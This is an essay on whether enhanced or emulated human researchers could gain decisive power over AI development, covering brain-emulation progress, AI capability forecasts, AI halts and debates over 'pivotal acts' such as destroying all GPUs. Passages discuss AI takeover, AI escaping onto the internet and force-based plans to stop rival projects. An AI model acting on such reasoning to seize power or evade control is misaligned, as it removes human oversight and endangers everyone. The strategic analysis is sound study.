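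These arguments make a strong case that enhanced researchers could have great influence, and a weaker one that they could dominate the world. People who were visibly right about hard questions would gain influence fairly easily, particularly if governments had funded their enhancement to get their advice. To dominate the world, they would need an invention that gave a few people more force than a state and that they could build without the state's help.

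AGI is the most plausible route to decisive power for biologically enhanced researchers. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes research that depends on huge computers, which governments can find and regulate, from theoretical research that needs only conversation and ordinary computers. Theoretical research benefits most from very intelligent people and is the hardest to police. Researchers able to work out how to align an artificial mind might therefore also discover a cheap way to build one, and they might be the only people who knew about it.

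## Whether the group would be ahead of AI systems

Even if the group could outthink every other person, it would have no lead if AI systems could outthink it. That depends on which technology arrives first. AI might overtake human researchers before anyone has been enhanced or emulated. Governments might halt AI development long enough for enhancement to catch up. Or a company or government might stop at a limited AI system and use it to build emulations.

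### Brain emulation in 2026

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work more modestly, as combining models that other scientists had already published. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, based on a map of a real fly's brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the program feeds sensory input from the simulated body into the brain model and sends signals from a few neurons back to the body.

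A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon used a few of them, and its staff set by hand how strongly each affected movement. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The company compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. What the simulated fly saw had little effect on its behaviour, and the model can't learn.

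Two weeks later, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton posted an experiment in reply. As The Transmitter reported, Brunton's team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. In *The digital sphinx*, the team trained a network to translate between the two until the fly walked. This worked even though worms have no legs, so lifelike walking is poor evidence that a brain model is right. Eon's model may still capture something real about feeding and grooming, because experiments on living flies had already linked those behaviours to particular neurons.

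Neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of this worm's roughly 300 neurons for nearly four decades and still can't emulate the worm. Davy Deng, who is working on the problem at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information. Deng wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Some data of this kind is appearing. Google Research has released a preliminary dataset that records both the activity and the structure of one young zebrafish's brain. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026.

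Larger brains will take much longer to map. Mapping the fly's brain took hundreds of scientists six years, and according to the McGovern Institute, researchers expect the mouse's to take another 10 to 15 years. A human brain is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's.

### When a human emulation could arrive

Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 survey of brain emulation, gives optimistic dates. If researchers first emulate a brain of fewer than a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer.

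Djbinder largely agrees but thinks that even this emulation would be little use as a researcher. It would probably be a generic brain rather than a copy of a particular person, with fixed connections that left it unable to learn. To make it learn, researchers would have to find out how each type of neuron changes over hours and days. Microscopes that can resolve synapses destroy the tissue, so each sample shows only one moment. Djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and nobody knows how many the work would need. Small errors in the rules for how neurons change might also change the person. Some drugs and even single genetic variants affect how people learn and feel, so a faulty emulation might resemble the original person after years of drug use.

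Advanced AI would remove some of this work. When experts checked a computer's tracing of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, they spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. A capable AI system could do the checking, but it couldn't make living tissue grow faster. Djbinder estimates that once AGI exists, finding the learning rules would take three to twelve months, because each batch of lab-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take another two to four months, and scanning a person two to four more.

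Those steps add up to between 7 and 20 months, but Djbinder expects emulation to follow AGI by years rather than months because so much could go wrong. A team might destroy a brain by scanning it, and only then discover that the scan had missed an important molecule. A cautious team would also want to test monkeys before people. The extra time seems a sensible allowance for a project nobody has attempted, though it is based on a judgement about likely setbacks rather than a physical limit.

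Few people expect emulation to come first. In early 2024, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 1% chance that mind uploading would happen before AGI.

### AI systems in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the system can complete half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time barely changed.

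The horizon is measured in human working time. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They can also work in very large numbers. djbinder estimates that the chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a frontier AI model, so the chips for four to eight emulations could run 10,000 agents.

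Working around the clock, 10,000 agents would do 960,000 hours of work in four days. A hundred emulations running day and night at five times human speed would take 80 days to do the same number of hours. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a talented researcher's, and many agents might duplicate one another's work. But AI companies can already assemble the kind of large, fast digital workforce that Salamon and Shulman expected emulation to provide.

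AI companies also hope that agents will do the work intended for the enhanced researchers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company already has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI expects a more capable successor could work on alignment too. However, Yudkowsky and Soares are most worried about problems for which the first real test might be fatal, and those are hard to turn into well-defined tasks.

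AI systems are weaker at tasks whose answers are hard to score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. AI performance is uneven even on routine research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models. An enhanced researcher who started work today might therefore be well ahead of AI in deciding what to study and judging whether an argument holds, but behind it in carrying out the work.

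That advantage may not last long enough for anyone to use it. METR (2026) estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Largely because of that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, though people still set its research priorities.

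Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts are flawed because they are based on benchmarks rather than real work. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 41-fold error makes the forecasts only about 19 months too early. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than the forecasts predicted, so the delay could be much longer. But human emulation is at least twenty years away at the present pace, so AI would still arrive first even if the forecasts were wrong by a decade.

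### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

Trying to speed up emulation might also speed up AI. Salamon raised this problem in 2011, and some opponents of emulation research have since built on it to argue that the research does more harm than good.

Before researchers can emulate a whole brain, they will produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how one neuron learns or how a small piece of cortex works. AI companies would quickly use anything that made their systems more capable. But a safe emulation needs nearly everything that makes a person humane, so most of its benefit comes at the very end. If the project stalls halfway, as difficult projects often do, AI developers will have the useful parts, but there will be no trustworthy emulated researcher. Machine learning makes this outcome more likely, because a team that trains a network to fill the gaps in its brain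 model may get something that works well but is less and less like a person.

Defenders of the research have suggested several ways to avoid this problem. A team could copy the brain without trying to understand it, but the same tools could also copy just part of a brain. It could leave out the slow processes behind learning, which are probably the most valuable to AI companies, but then the emulation would be accurate for only about a minute. It could work in secret, but hundreds of people would have to stay quiet for many years.

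A better reply is that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. Djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The opponents answer that neuroscience has been useless to AI companies because it hasn't got very far, and that a project close to success would be useful to them. They also point to Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to find the brain's "core algorithm".

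The objection is weak while AI companies are advancing so quickly by other means. It would matter much more during a halt, when emulation might be one of the few well-funded ways to learn more about how intelligence works. The emulation project might be the first to discover a way to train capable AI on far fewer chips, which would make the halt harder to enforce.

### If AI overtakes people first

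On present trends, AI systems will be better researchers than any human long before the first person is emulated. The first researchers born with strong genetic enhancements would come even later, probably not before about 2060.

The lead would then belong to the companies that own the best AI systems, to governments that control those companies, or to the systems themselves if nobody could control them. Human owners might not keep the lead for long. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model.

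An AI company could still build emulations a year or more later, but it would choose whom to scan and would own the chips. Djbinder expects the emulations to be far less capable than AI systems by then, because a faithful copy of a brain keeps all its inefficiencies. People might trust a copied researcher more than an AI system and so ask the researcher for advice. The researcher would have influence as long as the AI's owners were willing to listen.

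### If governments halt AI development

A halt would give enhanced researchers their best chance of a lead, but it would have to last a long time. The table assumes that the halt has the same chance of collapsing every year, and shows how likely it is to last 2 years, 22 years (until about 2048, Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation) and 34 years (until 2060).

| Chance of collapse each year | Survives 2 years | Survives 22 years | Survives 34 years |
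|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 64% | 50% |
| 5% | 90% | 32% | 17% |
| 10% | 81% | 10% | 3% |

These figures cover only the wait for the first researchers, who would then need years or decades to solve alignment. A real halt might become more stable as institutions developed to support it, or less stable as computers became cheaper.

Existing AI models would also remain usable after a halt. If development had stopped in November 2026, anyone with access would still have had systems that could do a day's skilled work. The enhanced group would have to outperform ordinary researchers using those systems. It probably would on questions of judgement, where METR found AI weakest, but its advantage would be smaller in programming or in mathematics with checkable proofs.

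The group would not be the only one with a lead. The governments enforcing the halt would have to know where the world's large clusters of AI chips were and be able to shut them down. A group of emulations would need so many of these chips that it could run only with the governments' permission. Biologically enhanced researchers would be freer, because they wouldn't need a data centre to think. Anyone who secretly continued AI development would be a more dangerous rival. If their systems became superhuman, the group could lose a lead that had taken decades to build.

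### If a limited AI builds the emulations

The wait could be much shorter if developers stopped at an AI system that was very good at neuroscience but not yet able to take over AI research. AI is already helping with the early stages. The McGovern Institute reports that Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT, is building AI agents to help map the brain's wiring. With a much more capable system, the project might take one to three years. Even a halt with a 10% chance of collapsing each year would probably last that long.

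It may be hard to build such a system and stop there. Djbinder thinks that working out how neurons learn would take an AI close to AGI. A system that can plan experiments, write simulations and interpret the results for a brain project can do much the same for an AI project. Its owner would therefore have to avoid using it for AI research, its most profitable use, and rivals would have to hold back too. If one rival carried on and time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, its AI would be able to do tasks four times as long after 7 months and nearly fifty times as long after 20. The first human emulation would then already be behind AI systems when it started running.

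If everyone did stop improving AI, emulated researchers might lead in the work that limited AI did badly, and could use AI for the rest. At five times human speed, they could also do more thinking in the same time than any biological rival. But the owner of the AI system would have had a lead before the emulations existed, and would keep it afterwards. The owner could emulate more people or different ones, or end the pause. The emulated researchers could get ahead of the owner only if they gained control of their own computers, or if the owner had agreed to terms that someone else could enforce.

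## Pivotal acts carried out by emulated researchers

Some people want to stop at a limited AI and use it to emulate researchers who would end the danger from AI for good. They call an action that does this, or greatly improves the odds, a "pivotal act". If performing one requires the ability to overpower the rest of the world, then asking safety researchers to perform one means asking them to hold decisive power, however modest their intentions.

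### What makes an act pivotal

Yudkowsky defined the term "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The word "pivotal" once covered catastrophes too, but by late 2021 alignment researchers were using it only for good events that settle the outcome or make a good outcome far more likely.

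Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards. Red aces are superintelligent AIs that treat humanity well, and black aces are ones that destroy it. Most of the other cards are lesser AI systems, and the dealing continues however many come up. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal even though the game would go on, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

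Yudkowsky made the standard this strict because he expected people to defend comfortable research with strained arguments. For example, someone studying how self-driving trucks affect jobs might argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Curing cancer would not be pivotal either, and neither would an expensive treatment that added 5 IQ points and worked unreliably on people who were already very clever, which is close to what embryo selection offers. Human enhancement qualifies only if the best enhanced people are significantly and qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced people.

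Uploading people and running them at speeds closer to an AI's also qualifies as a pivotal act. But Arbital includes brain scanning in its list of catastrophes too, because a very detailed scan might reveal the brain's learning algorithms and quickly lead to an unaligned brain-like AI.

The forum user Raemon complains in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* that people now use the term for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter replies that a delay can be pivotal if someone has a second plan for turning the extra years into lasting safety. Emulated researchers could be that second plan, since they would do more thinking each year.

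### Why one safe project might not be enough

Suppose a careful company builds a powerful AI that reliably follows instructions. Other developers still have plenty of chips, and published research keeps making those chips more useful. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that within two years of the first group being able to destroy the world, five more will be able to, and weaker and weaker groups will follow. Eventually one of them will build a lethal AI by accident, so somebody has to prevent this in the short time after the first success.

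Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act, one that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI, would take a powerful AI. He argues that if people could do it unaided, they could do it now, and he knows of no way. An AI too weak to be dangerous would, in his view, also be too weak to do it. He therefore looks for the least dangerous task that would still be enough. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs. He chose it because he wanted to be frank about how frightening any such task would be.

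The AI would not need to share every human value. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls alignment lethally difficult, meaning that it is hard to get a powerful AI to do something useful on this scale without killing literally everyone. People could give an AI that met this standard one enormous engineering job, but they could not safely let it run the world.

### From a limited AI to a fully aligned one

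In the emulation version, the limited AI does the engineering and people work out what humanity wants. Arbital describes an AI that is not allowed to model human minds in any detail but can build molecular machines. Its operators ask for a device that scans brains and runs them quickly and accurately, and the AI finds a way to build one without simulating whole brains as tests. The operators then upload about fifty researchers, who try to solve alignment while running at 10,000 times human speed. Arbital counts the uploading as pivotal even though the researchers might fail, because they would have decades or centuries to do work they would otherwise have to rush.

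One defender of pivotal acts wants the researchers to finish by building an AI that follows humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This defender says the plan need not involve "physically messing with anyone else" if the developers have a long enough lead and the emulations work quickly. The finished AI would then have to persuade the world to stop risking catastrophe, without deceiving or manipulating anyone. If somebody was about to destroy the world in the meantime, the emulations or their AI would have to intervene. The defender admits that this is a lot to ask, but expects building the CEV AI to be harder.

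With a two-year lead, researchers running at 10,000 times human speed would experience 20,000 years. But they would complete only about 20 years of ordinary research if a tenth of the work could not be sped up, or about 200 years if a hundredth could not. At five times human speed, they would complete at most ten years of research. So unless alignment research is almost entirely theoretical, the developers may need a longer lead, and they might have to stop their rivals to get it.

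A 10,000-fold speed-up would also be far beyond what today's chips allow. Some people who have discussed the plan also object that any computer able to run a human mind that fast could run an AI at least as capable, so a lethal AI might come first. One answer is that the limited AI could also design the computers, which rivals would not have. But then the operators would already own a machine that could build extraordinary things, including weapons, before they had scanned any researchers.

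Even complete freedom from rivals might not give the researchers centuries to think. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes a group that keeps improving an enhancement method and tries each version on only a quarter of its members, in case it has side effects. The group builds a limited AI that uploads them, removes every outside threat and lets a majority decide when to launch a final AI. A majority can also take away a member's vote. The members with the latest version, who are the most capable, then discover that it has changed what they care about. They have good reason to push for an early launch, before the others find out and take away their votes, and they may also be the most persuasive people in the group.

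The group might then launch an AI whose aims nobody had examined properly. Building an AI that pursues a chosen aim takes a different skill from judging whether the aim is good, just as engineers who can put a person on the moon can't necessarily predict how doing so will change society. One published version of CEV, modelled on a parliament, gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, a flaw that went unnoticed for years. Emulations of unenhanced people would not start with a hidden difference in values, but they would have plenty of time to develop one over 20,000 years.

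The defender of the CEV plan no longer recommends it. They now think alignment is too hard for humanity to rely on any AI for its survival, and would prefer the halt that MIRI (2024) called for, followed by human enhancement. Governments would then have the power, from the beginning, to stop a project.

### Whether ending the danger takes decisive power

There is a short argument that any group able to end the danger must have decisive power:

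1. To end the danger, a group must be able to stop every other project that might build a lethal AI.
2. A group that can stop every such project could dominate the world.
3. So a group that can end the danger has a decisive strategic advantage.

Bostrom's term describes what a group could do, so a group would have this advantage even if it planned to hand its power back the next day.

The argument applies well to pivotal acts that rely on force. Destroying the world's GPUs once would achieve little, because manufacturers would make more. The group would have to keep destroying them for as long as the danger lasted, while every government that had lost its data centres treated it as an enemy. It would need to defeat the world's armed forces, deter them or win their governments over. One sceptic doubted that an AI able to do this safely would be much easier to build than a fully aligned one.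 If the limited AI isn't much easier to build, there is little point in settling for it.

A narrower weapon would probably not avoid this conclusion. In reply to the sceptic, another commenter suggested tiny machines that would destroy GPUs, be extremely hard to eradicate and do little else. With these machines alone, their makers could block one technology but could not tax or govern anybody. However, chip designers would look for ways around the machines, so the makers would have to keep adapting them. Anyone who could do that could probably also build machines that destroyed other things.

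Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested a less destructive plan, in which thousands of very fast emulations of the best thinkers would monitor AI projects around the world and intervene locally before any project became dangerous. This would spare most people's property, but the emulations would need the power to intervene anywhere, including in nuclear states that refused them access. That power would come close to meeting Pimpale's stricter definition of a decisive advantage, which requires the ability to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology.

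The first premise fails if the group can rely on persuasion. If emulated researchers convinced governments to stop every dangerous project, they would have enormous influence, as Szilard did, but only the governments would have the power to enforce the halt.

This is only true if people can resist the persuasion. An AI that could talk anyone into anything would give its owners control of every army. Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, counts automated media campaigns to shut down competitors as a kind of sabotage, alongside hacking. One test is whether the group could convince the world of something false. A group that could win people over only with claims they could check for themselves would have much less power than one that could make them believe anything.

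The CEV plan relies on persuasion but keeps force in reserve. Unless they were so far ahead that nobody else came close, the emulations or their AI would have to be able to stop anyone about to destroy the world. The finished AI might also have a decisive advantage even if its makers did not. Its makers would have decided whose wishes it followed, how it resolved disagreements and who, if anyone, could switch it off. Making these decisions would be more like writing a constitution than ruling a country, but the decisions might be permanent.

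Emulated researchers could also try to prevent accidental misalignment by publishing a complete method for aligning AI. In one thought experiment, someone writes an article about alignment that is so clear and spreads so widely that no one could build a misaligned AI by accident. The author needs only an internet connection and gains no authority over anyone. The knowledge itself restrains developers, much as a shared moral code would in Bostrom's broadest kind of singleton.

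Publishing the method would be enough only if nearly every developer used it and nobody wanted to build a lethal AI on purpose. If the method made AI ten times as expensive, careless developers would be tempted to skip it. The researchers would also have an advantage until they published, because they would be the only people who knew how to build a superintelligence safely.

The first premise also doesn't fit Arbital's definition, under which an act can be pivotal without stopping anyone, as long as it greatly improves the odds. In Arbital's example, the operators of the limited AI perform the pivotal act, and the emulated researchers are the result of that act. Ruling the world might not be enough either, since Arbital treats a unified world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies as only a borderline case.

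The argument supports only a weaker conclusion. If some developers will neither listen to the evidence nor use a safe method, somebody must be able to stop them, but it doesn't have to be the researchers.

### Critch's objections

Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks that a team would do harm merely by planning to use AGI to shut down every other project by force. He counts as force any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured such a plan, though he said in 2022 that the successful AI companies did not.

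A team with this plan would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. Other institutions would find the team hard to trust and stop cooperating with it. As the team grew, its members would also start to distrust one another, especially newcomers whose opinions sounded like an outsider's. If the technology worked, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could shut them down, and might act rashly.

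The plan would not stay secret, because people change jobs. Rival companies would learn that the team was prepared to destroy their hardware. They would fear losing their say over the future, or even getting hurt in an attack that went wrong. They would then hurry and take more risks, so the plan could make the race it was meant to end more dangerous.

These objections apply to emulation too, and in some ways more strongly. Rivals would know about the project years in advance. They would have to guess what fifty people might decide after thousands of years of thought, and might never get another chance to object, so they would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before the first upload. Staff turnover would be less of a problem because emulations can't easily leave for a competitor, though the engineers who ran their computers could.

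One reader replied that a team's original plan would hardly matter. Once the team had an aligned AI, it would ask the AI what to do, and the AI would talk the team out of a bad plan or into a good one. The reader expected rivals to understand this, so the plan shouldn't alarm them. Researchers who had centuries to reconsider might likewise abandon a bad plan. But this won't reassure rivals who don't trust a team to align its AI or to choose the right people to upload.

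Critch also thinks the reasoning behind the plan is faulty. He agrees that AGI could kill everyone, and that one safe project won't be enough if the world lets the others carry on, but he doesn't think it follows that the first group to build a safe AGI should attack the other projects. On the way to AGI, the group will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential people outside the competing projects. Some of them could then help bring in regulation.

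He accepts that humanity may need ways to disable computers in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, if an AI escapes onto the internet or a country develops one recklessly. But he thinks AI developers should not be the ones planning to build these tools. It is unclear whether his objection would apply to emulated safety researchers. They might not be competing to sell AI, but under the CEV plan they would be building the most powerful AI in the world.

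### Spreading the work over many institutions

Critch later called his alternative a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each make part of a large change. In his simplified example, the internet becomes much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse devices shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if some institutions designed the devices and others installed them in their own territories. Critch does not predict that a process will succeed, but he thinks it would be safer because the world would change gradually, and more practical because nobody would seem about to take over.

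Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs mainly because it was vaguer. He was right that the network would need about as much power as a pivotal act. But it matters who has that power, because twenty governments that had to agree before using it would be harder to turn into a dictatorship than fifty researchers who thought alike.

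Governments would also be slower and might never agree. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them to the difficulty of getting governments to act together. Even allowing for how rivals would react, Wentworth thought acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed. By that estimate, if acting alone had a 10% chance, joint action would have at most about 0.1%. Others cited the world's failure to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, as a sign that governments struggle even with easier cases.

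Wentworth gives no calculation to support such a large gap. His estimate also seems a poor fit for emulation, because a project that needs a government's money, permission and electricity is the hardest kind to carry out alone. The treaty MIRI now wants is also a joint effort.

Bensinger welcomed the discussion of pivotal processes, but thought that if humanity survives, there is only about a 2–5% chance that it will be through one. A commenter who preferred gradual change gave pivotal acts about the same chance. Bensinger's main worry was that people would become afraid to discuss pivotal acts. If humanity turned out to need one, a team might have to improvise it at the last minute instead of drawing on decades of open debate. He also thought that adding more partners and procedures would slow careful projects while careless ones kept going. He compared this to American regulators holding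 up Covid tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm from bad tests but caused much more harm by limiting testing.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about whether safety usually comes from single dramatic actions. A commenter in the discussion of *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* noted that a commando team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by seizing the control room and shutting down the reactor. But engineers mostly make nuclear power stations safe by adding many layers of protection. The commenter also expected developers to care more about alignment as AI became more powerful, because aligned systems might work better. Bensinger answered that we can learn little about AGI, which has no precedent, from general rules about complex systems, and that there is no smooth path to a good future unless people deliberately do something large.

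A reader of Critch's original post suggested a trade-off between technical and political ability. It runs from someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement with no political support to someone who already ruled the world and needed no special technology. Any realistic plan would need some of both abilities. Running researchers faster would mainly add technical ability. At 10,000 times human speed, on computers they controlled, they might be able to act almost alone. At five times human speed, on someone else's chips, they would need governments to hold back every rival for years while they worked, and any decisive power would belong to those governments.

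## Whether good intentions would limit the group's power

Most people who propose emulating or enhancing safety researchers would choose people they trust. A group of good people might never misuse enormous power, but they would still have it. The power might change them, and even those who stayed good could make a catastrophic mistake.

### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes having power over someone from using it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices as they please, without having to consider the other's interests or opinions. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never punish the slave or give an unwelcome order, but the slave does as he likes only because the master lets him. Interference can also happen without domination. A tax restricts what citizens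 can do with their money, but the government that imposes it does not dominate them if they can contest the tax in court and vote the government out.

On this account, good intentions do not reduce a group's power. Suppose fifty emulated researchers gain a decisive strategic advantage, stop every dangerous AI project and otherwise leave the world alone. Countries still hold elections and pass laws, but each law stands only because the researchers don't object to it. A parliament that wanted to subsidise its chip industry would first try to find out what the researchers would tolerate. Politicians and journalists might avoid criticising them. Even if the researchers sincerely wanted to be ignored, nobody could be sure how long they would feel that way.

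The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a slave whose master will almost certainly never interfere is almost entirely free. Pettit answers that a slave could then become freer by flattering his master, which seems an odd way to gain freedom. Carter and Kramer reply that they already count the need to flatter as a loss of freedom, because the slave can't do as he likes without it. On either view, people who have to keep the powerful happy are less free. Unless the researchers' benevolence were extremely reliable, some people would feel the need to please them.

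Thomas Simpson raises a harder problem for Pettit. If being able to interfere with people is enough to dominate them, then any group of citizens large enough to overthrow the government dominates everyone else, and nobody has ever been free. One answer is that such a group would have to organise first, which would be very difficult for millions of strangers. But fifty copies of one researcher might agree in an afternoon.

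Supporters of emulation can accept all this and say that outcomes matter more. Yudkowsky expects unrestrained AI development to kill everyone, and living at the mercy of fifty decent people seems much better than dying, if those really are the alternatives. People would still suffer the loss of freedom Pettit describes, though it would be smaller if the researchers needed their advantage for five years than if they kept it forever. But accepting that loss is worthwhile only if the researchers stay decent and judge well.

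### Finding good reasons to take power

Yudkowsky himself gave one of the best-known reasons to doubt that the group would stay decent. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he argues that evolution has made people seek power without noticing that they want it. A revolutionary sincerely believes that the present rulers are corrupt and that he would govern better, but once in charge he becomes corrupt too, without having planned to. He inherited this pattern from ancestors who left more descendants because they did the same.

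If human brains are "corrupted hardware" in this way, the feeling that it would be right to take power is weak evidence that it would be. Suppose that taking power would benefit everyone in one case out of a hundred, and that it would feel right to the person doing it in that case and in 30% of the others. It would then feel right in about 31 cases, and the feeling would be correct in only one of them, or about 3%.

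A safety researcher facing an AI that might kill everyone could argue that the starting odds are much better than one in a hundred. At even odds, the same feeling would be correct 77% of the time. But the researcher estimates those odds with the same brain that produces the feeling, so the estimate may be unreliable too.

Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule against cheating to seize power, even for the good of the tribe. He thinks the rule should have no exception for cases where seizing power really would help, because everyone who wants power believes theirs is such a case. He regards it as a rule for creatures whose judgement fails in a predictable way, not as a basic moral truth, and he wouldn't apply it to a well-designed AI. He says power wouldn't corrupt an AI, because the tendency comes from particular circuits that human genes build.

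A faithful emulation would copy all of a person's motives, including any desire for power. This complicates Salamon's case for emulation, which was that people understand human motives better than those of an artificial mind. Enhancing the person's intelligence might not help either, since someone who reasons better can also make more convincing arguments for what they already want.

The evolutionary story is speculative, and Yudkowsky allowed that some readers would call it a just-so story. His rule forbids cheating but does not forbid holding power. Researchers whom governments had openly appointed and could dismiss would not be breaking it, but researchers who secretly used a limited AI to destroy other people's chips would be. The usual defence of such an act is that everyone will die otherwise, which may be true, but under Yudkowsky's rule people should distrust that kind of reason.

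### What happened when students gained followers

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments on whether power corrupts, in which some students at a Swiss business school controlled other students' pay. In the first experiment, each of 162 leaders made one anonymous decision that affected people in the same room. A leader could keep the standard payments, give up 10 points so that the followers gained, or take an extra 50 points and reduce the followers' total by 60.

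Leaders had either one or three followers and either three or four options. The fourth option gave the leader 150 points and reduced the followers' points by 180. Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39% chance of choosing selfishly. This rose to 61% with three followers, 59% with the fourth option, and 78% with both.

The second experiment was a better test of good intentions. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% chose the selfish option. The organisers announced this result, then had 168 leaders make fifteen decisions each. They gave 72 of those leaders two more followers after the fifth decision and a more selfish option after the tenth. Leaders earned between about $35 and $98, so they had money at stake in their choices.

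Bendahan and colleagues then looked at the leaders who had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not be selfish. During the last ten decisions, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never chose selfishly, compared with 19% of those who gained power. For leaders whose power grew, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly all five times in a stage rose from 20% to 25% to 39%, while for the others it stayed between 13% and 15%.

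Honesty did not seem to protect people from the effects of power. Students who scored higher for honesty on a personality test were less selfish at the start, but gaining power changed them about as much as it changed everyone else. This suggests that a sponsor who chose honest researchers would start with a less selfish group but could still expect its members to become more selfish. However, only 72 leaders gained power, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest protective effect. Power also had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone, but the experimenters measured the hormone without changing it, so it may not have caused the difference.

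The leaders' values may not have changed. With two more followers, the ordinary selfish choice took 20 points from each person instead of 60, and the extra option tripled the leader's possible gain. A student whose values stayed the same might have refused to take 60 points from one person but agreed to take 20 from each of three. This possibility is still worrying, because real power also offers larger rewards and spreads the harm over more people. But it differs from the process Yudkowsky describes, in which people come to believe that their selfish choices are good for everyone.

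Safety researchers would be more likely to keep power because they thought nobody else could use it safely than because they wanted money. A game about splitting money can't test for that motive.

### Whether power changes people or reveals them

Other research suggests that choosing people well might work. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment that measured moral identity, which is roughly how important being moral is to a person's sense of who they are. When they felt powerful, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful seemed to make those with a strong moral identity more alert to moral questions and those with a weak one less alert.

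Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes a related view, that power makes people less dependent on others and so freer to ignore what others want and pursue their own goals. Those goals are often selfish, but they needn't be. If this is right, power mostly reveals the character people already had, and a sponsor could look for people of good character.

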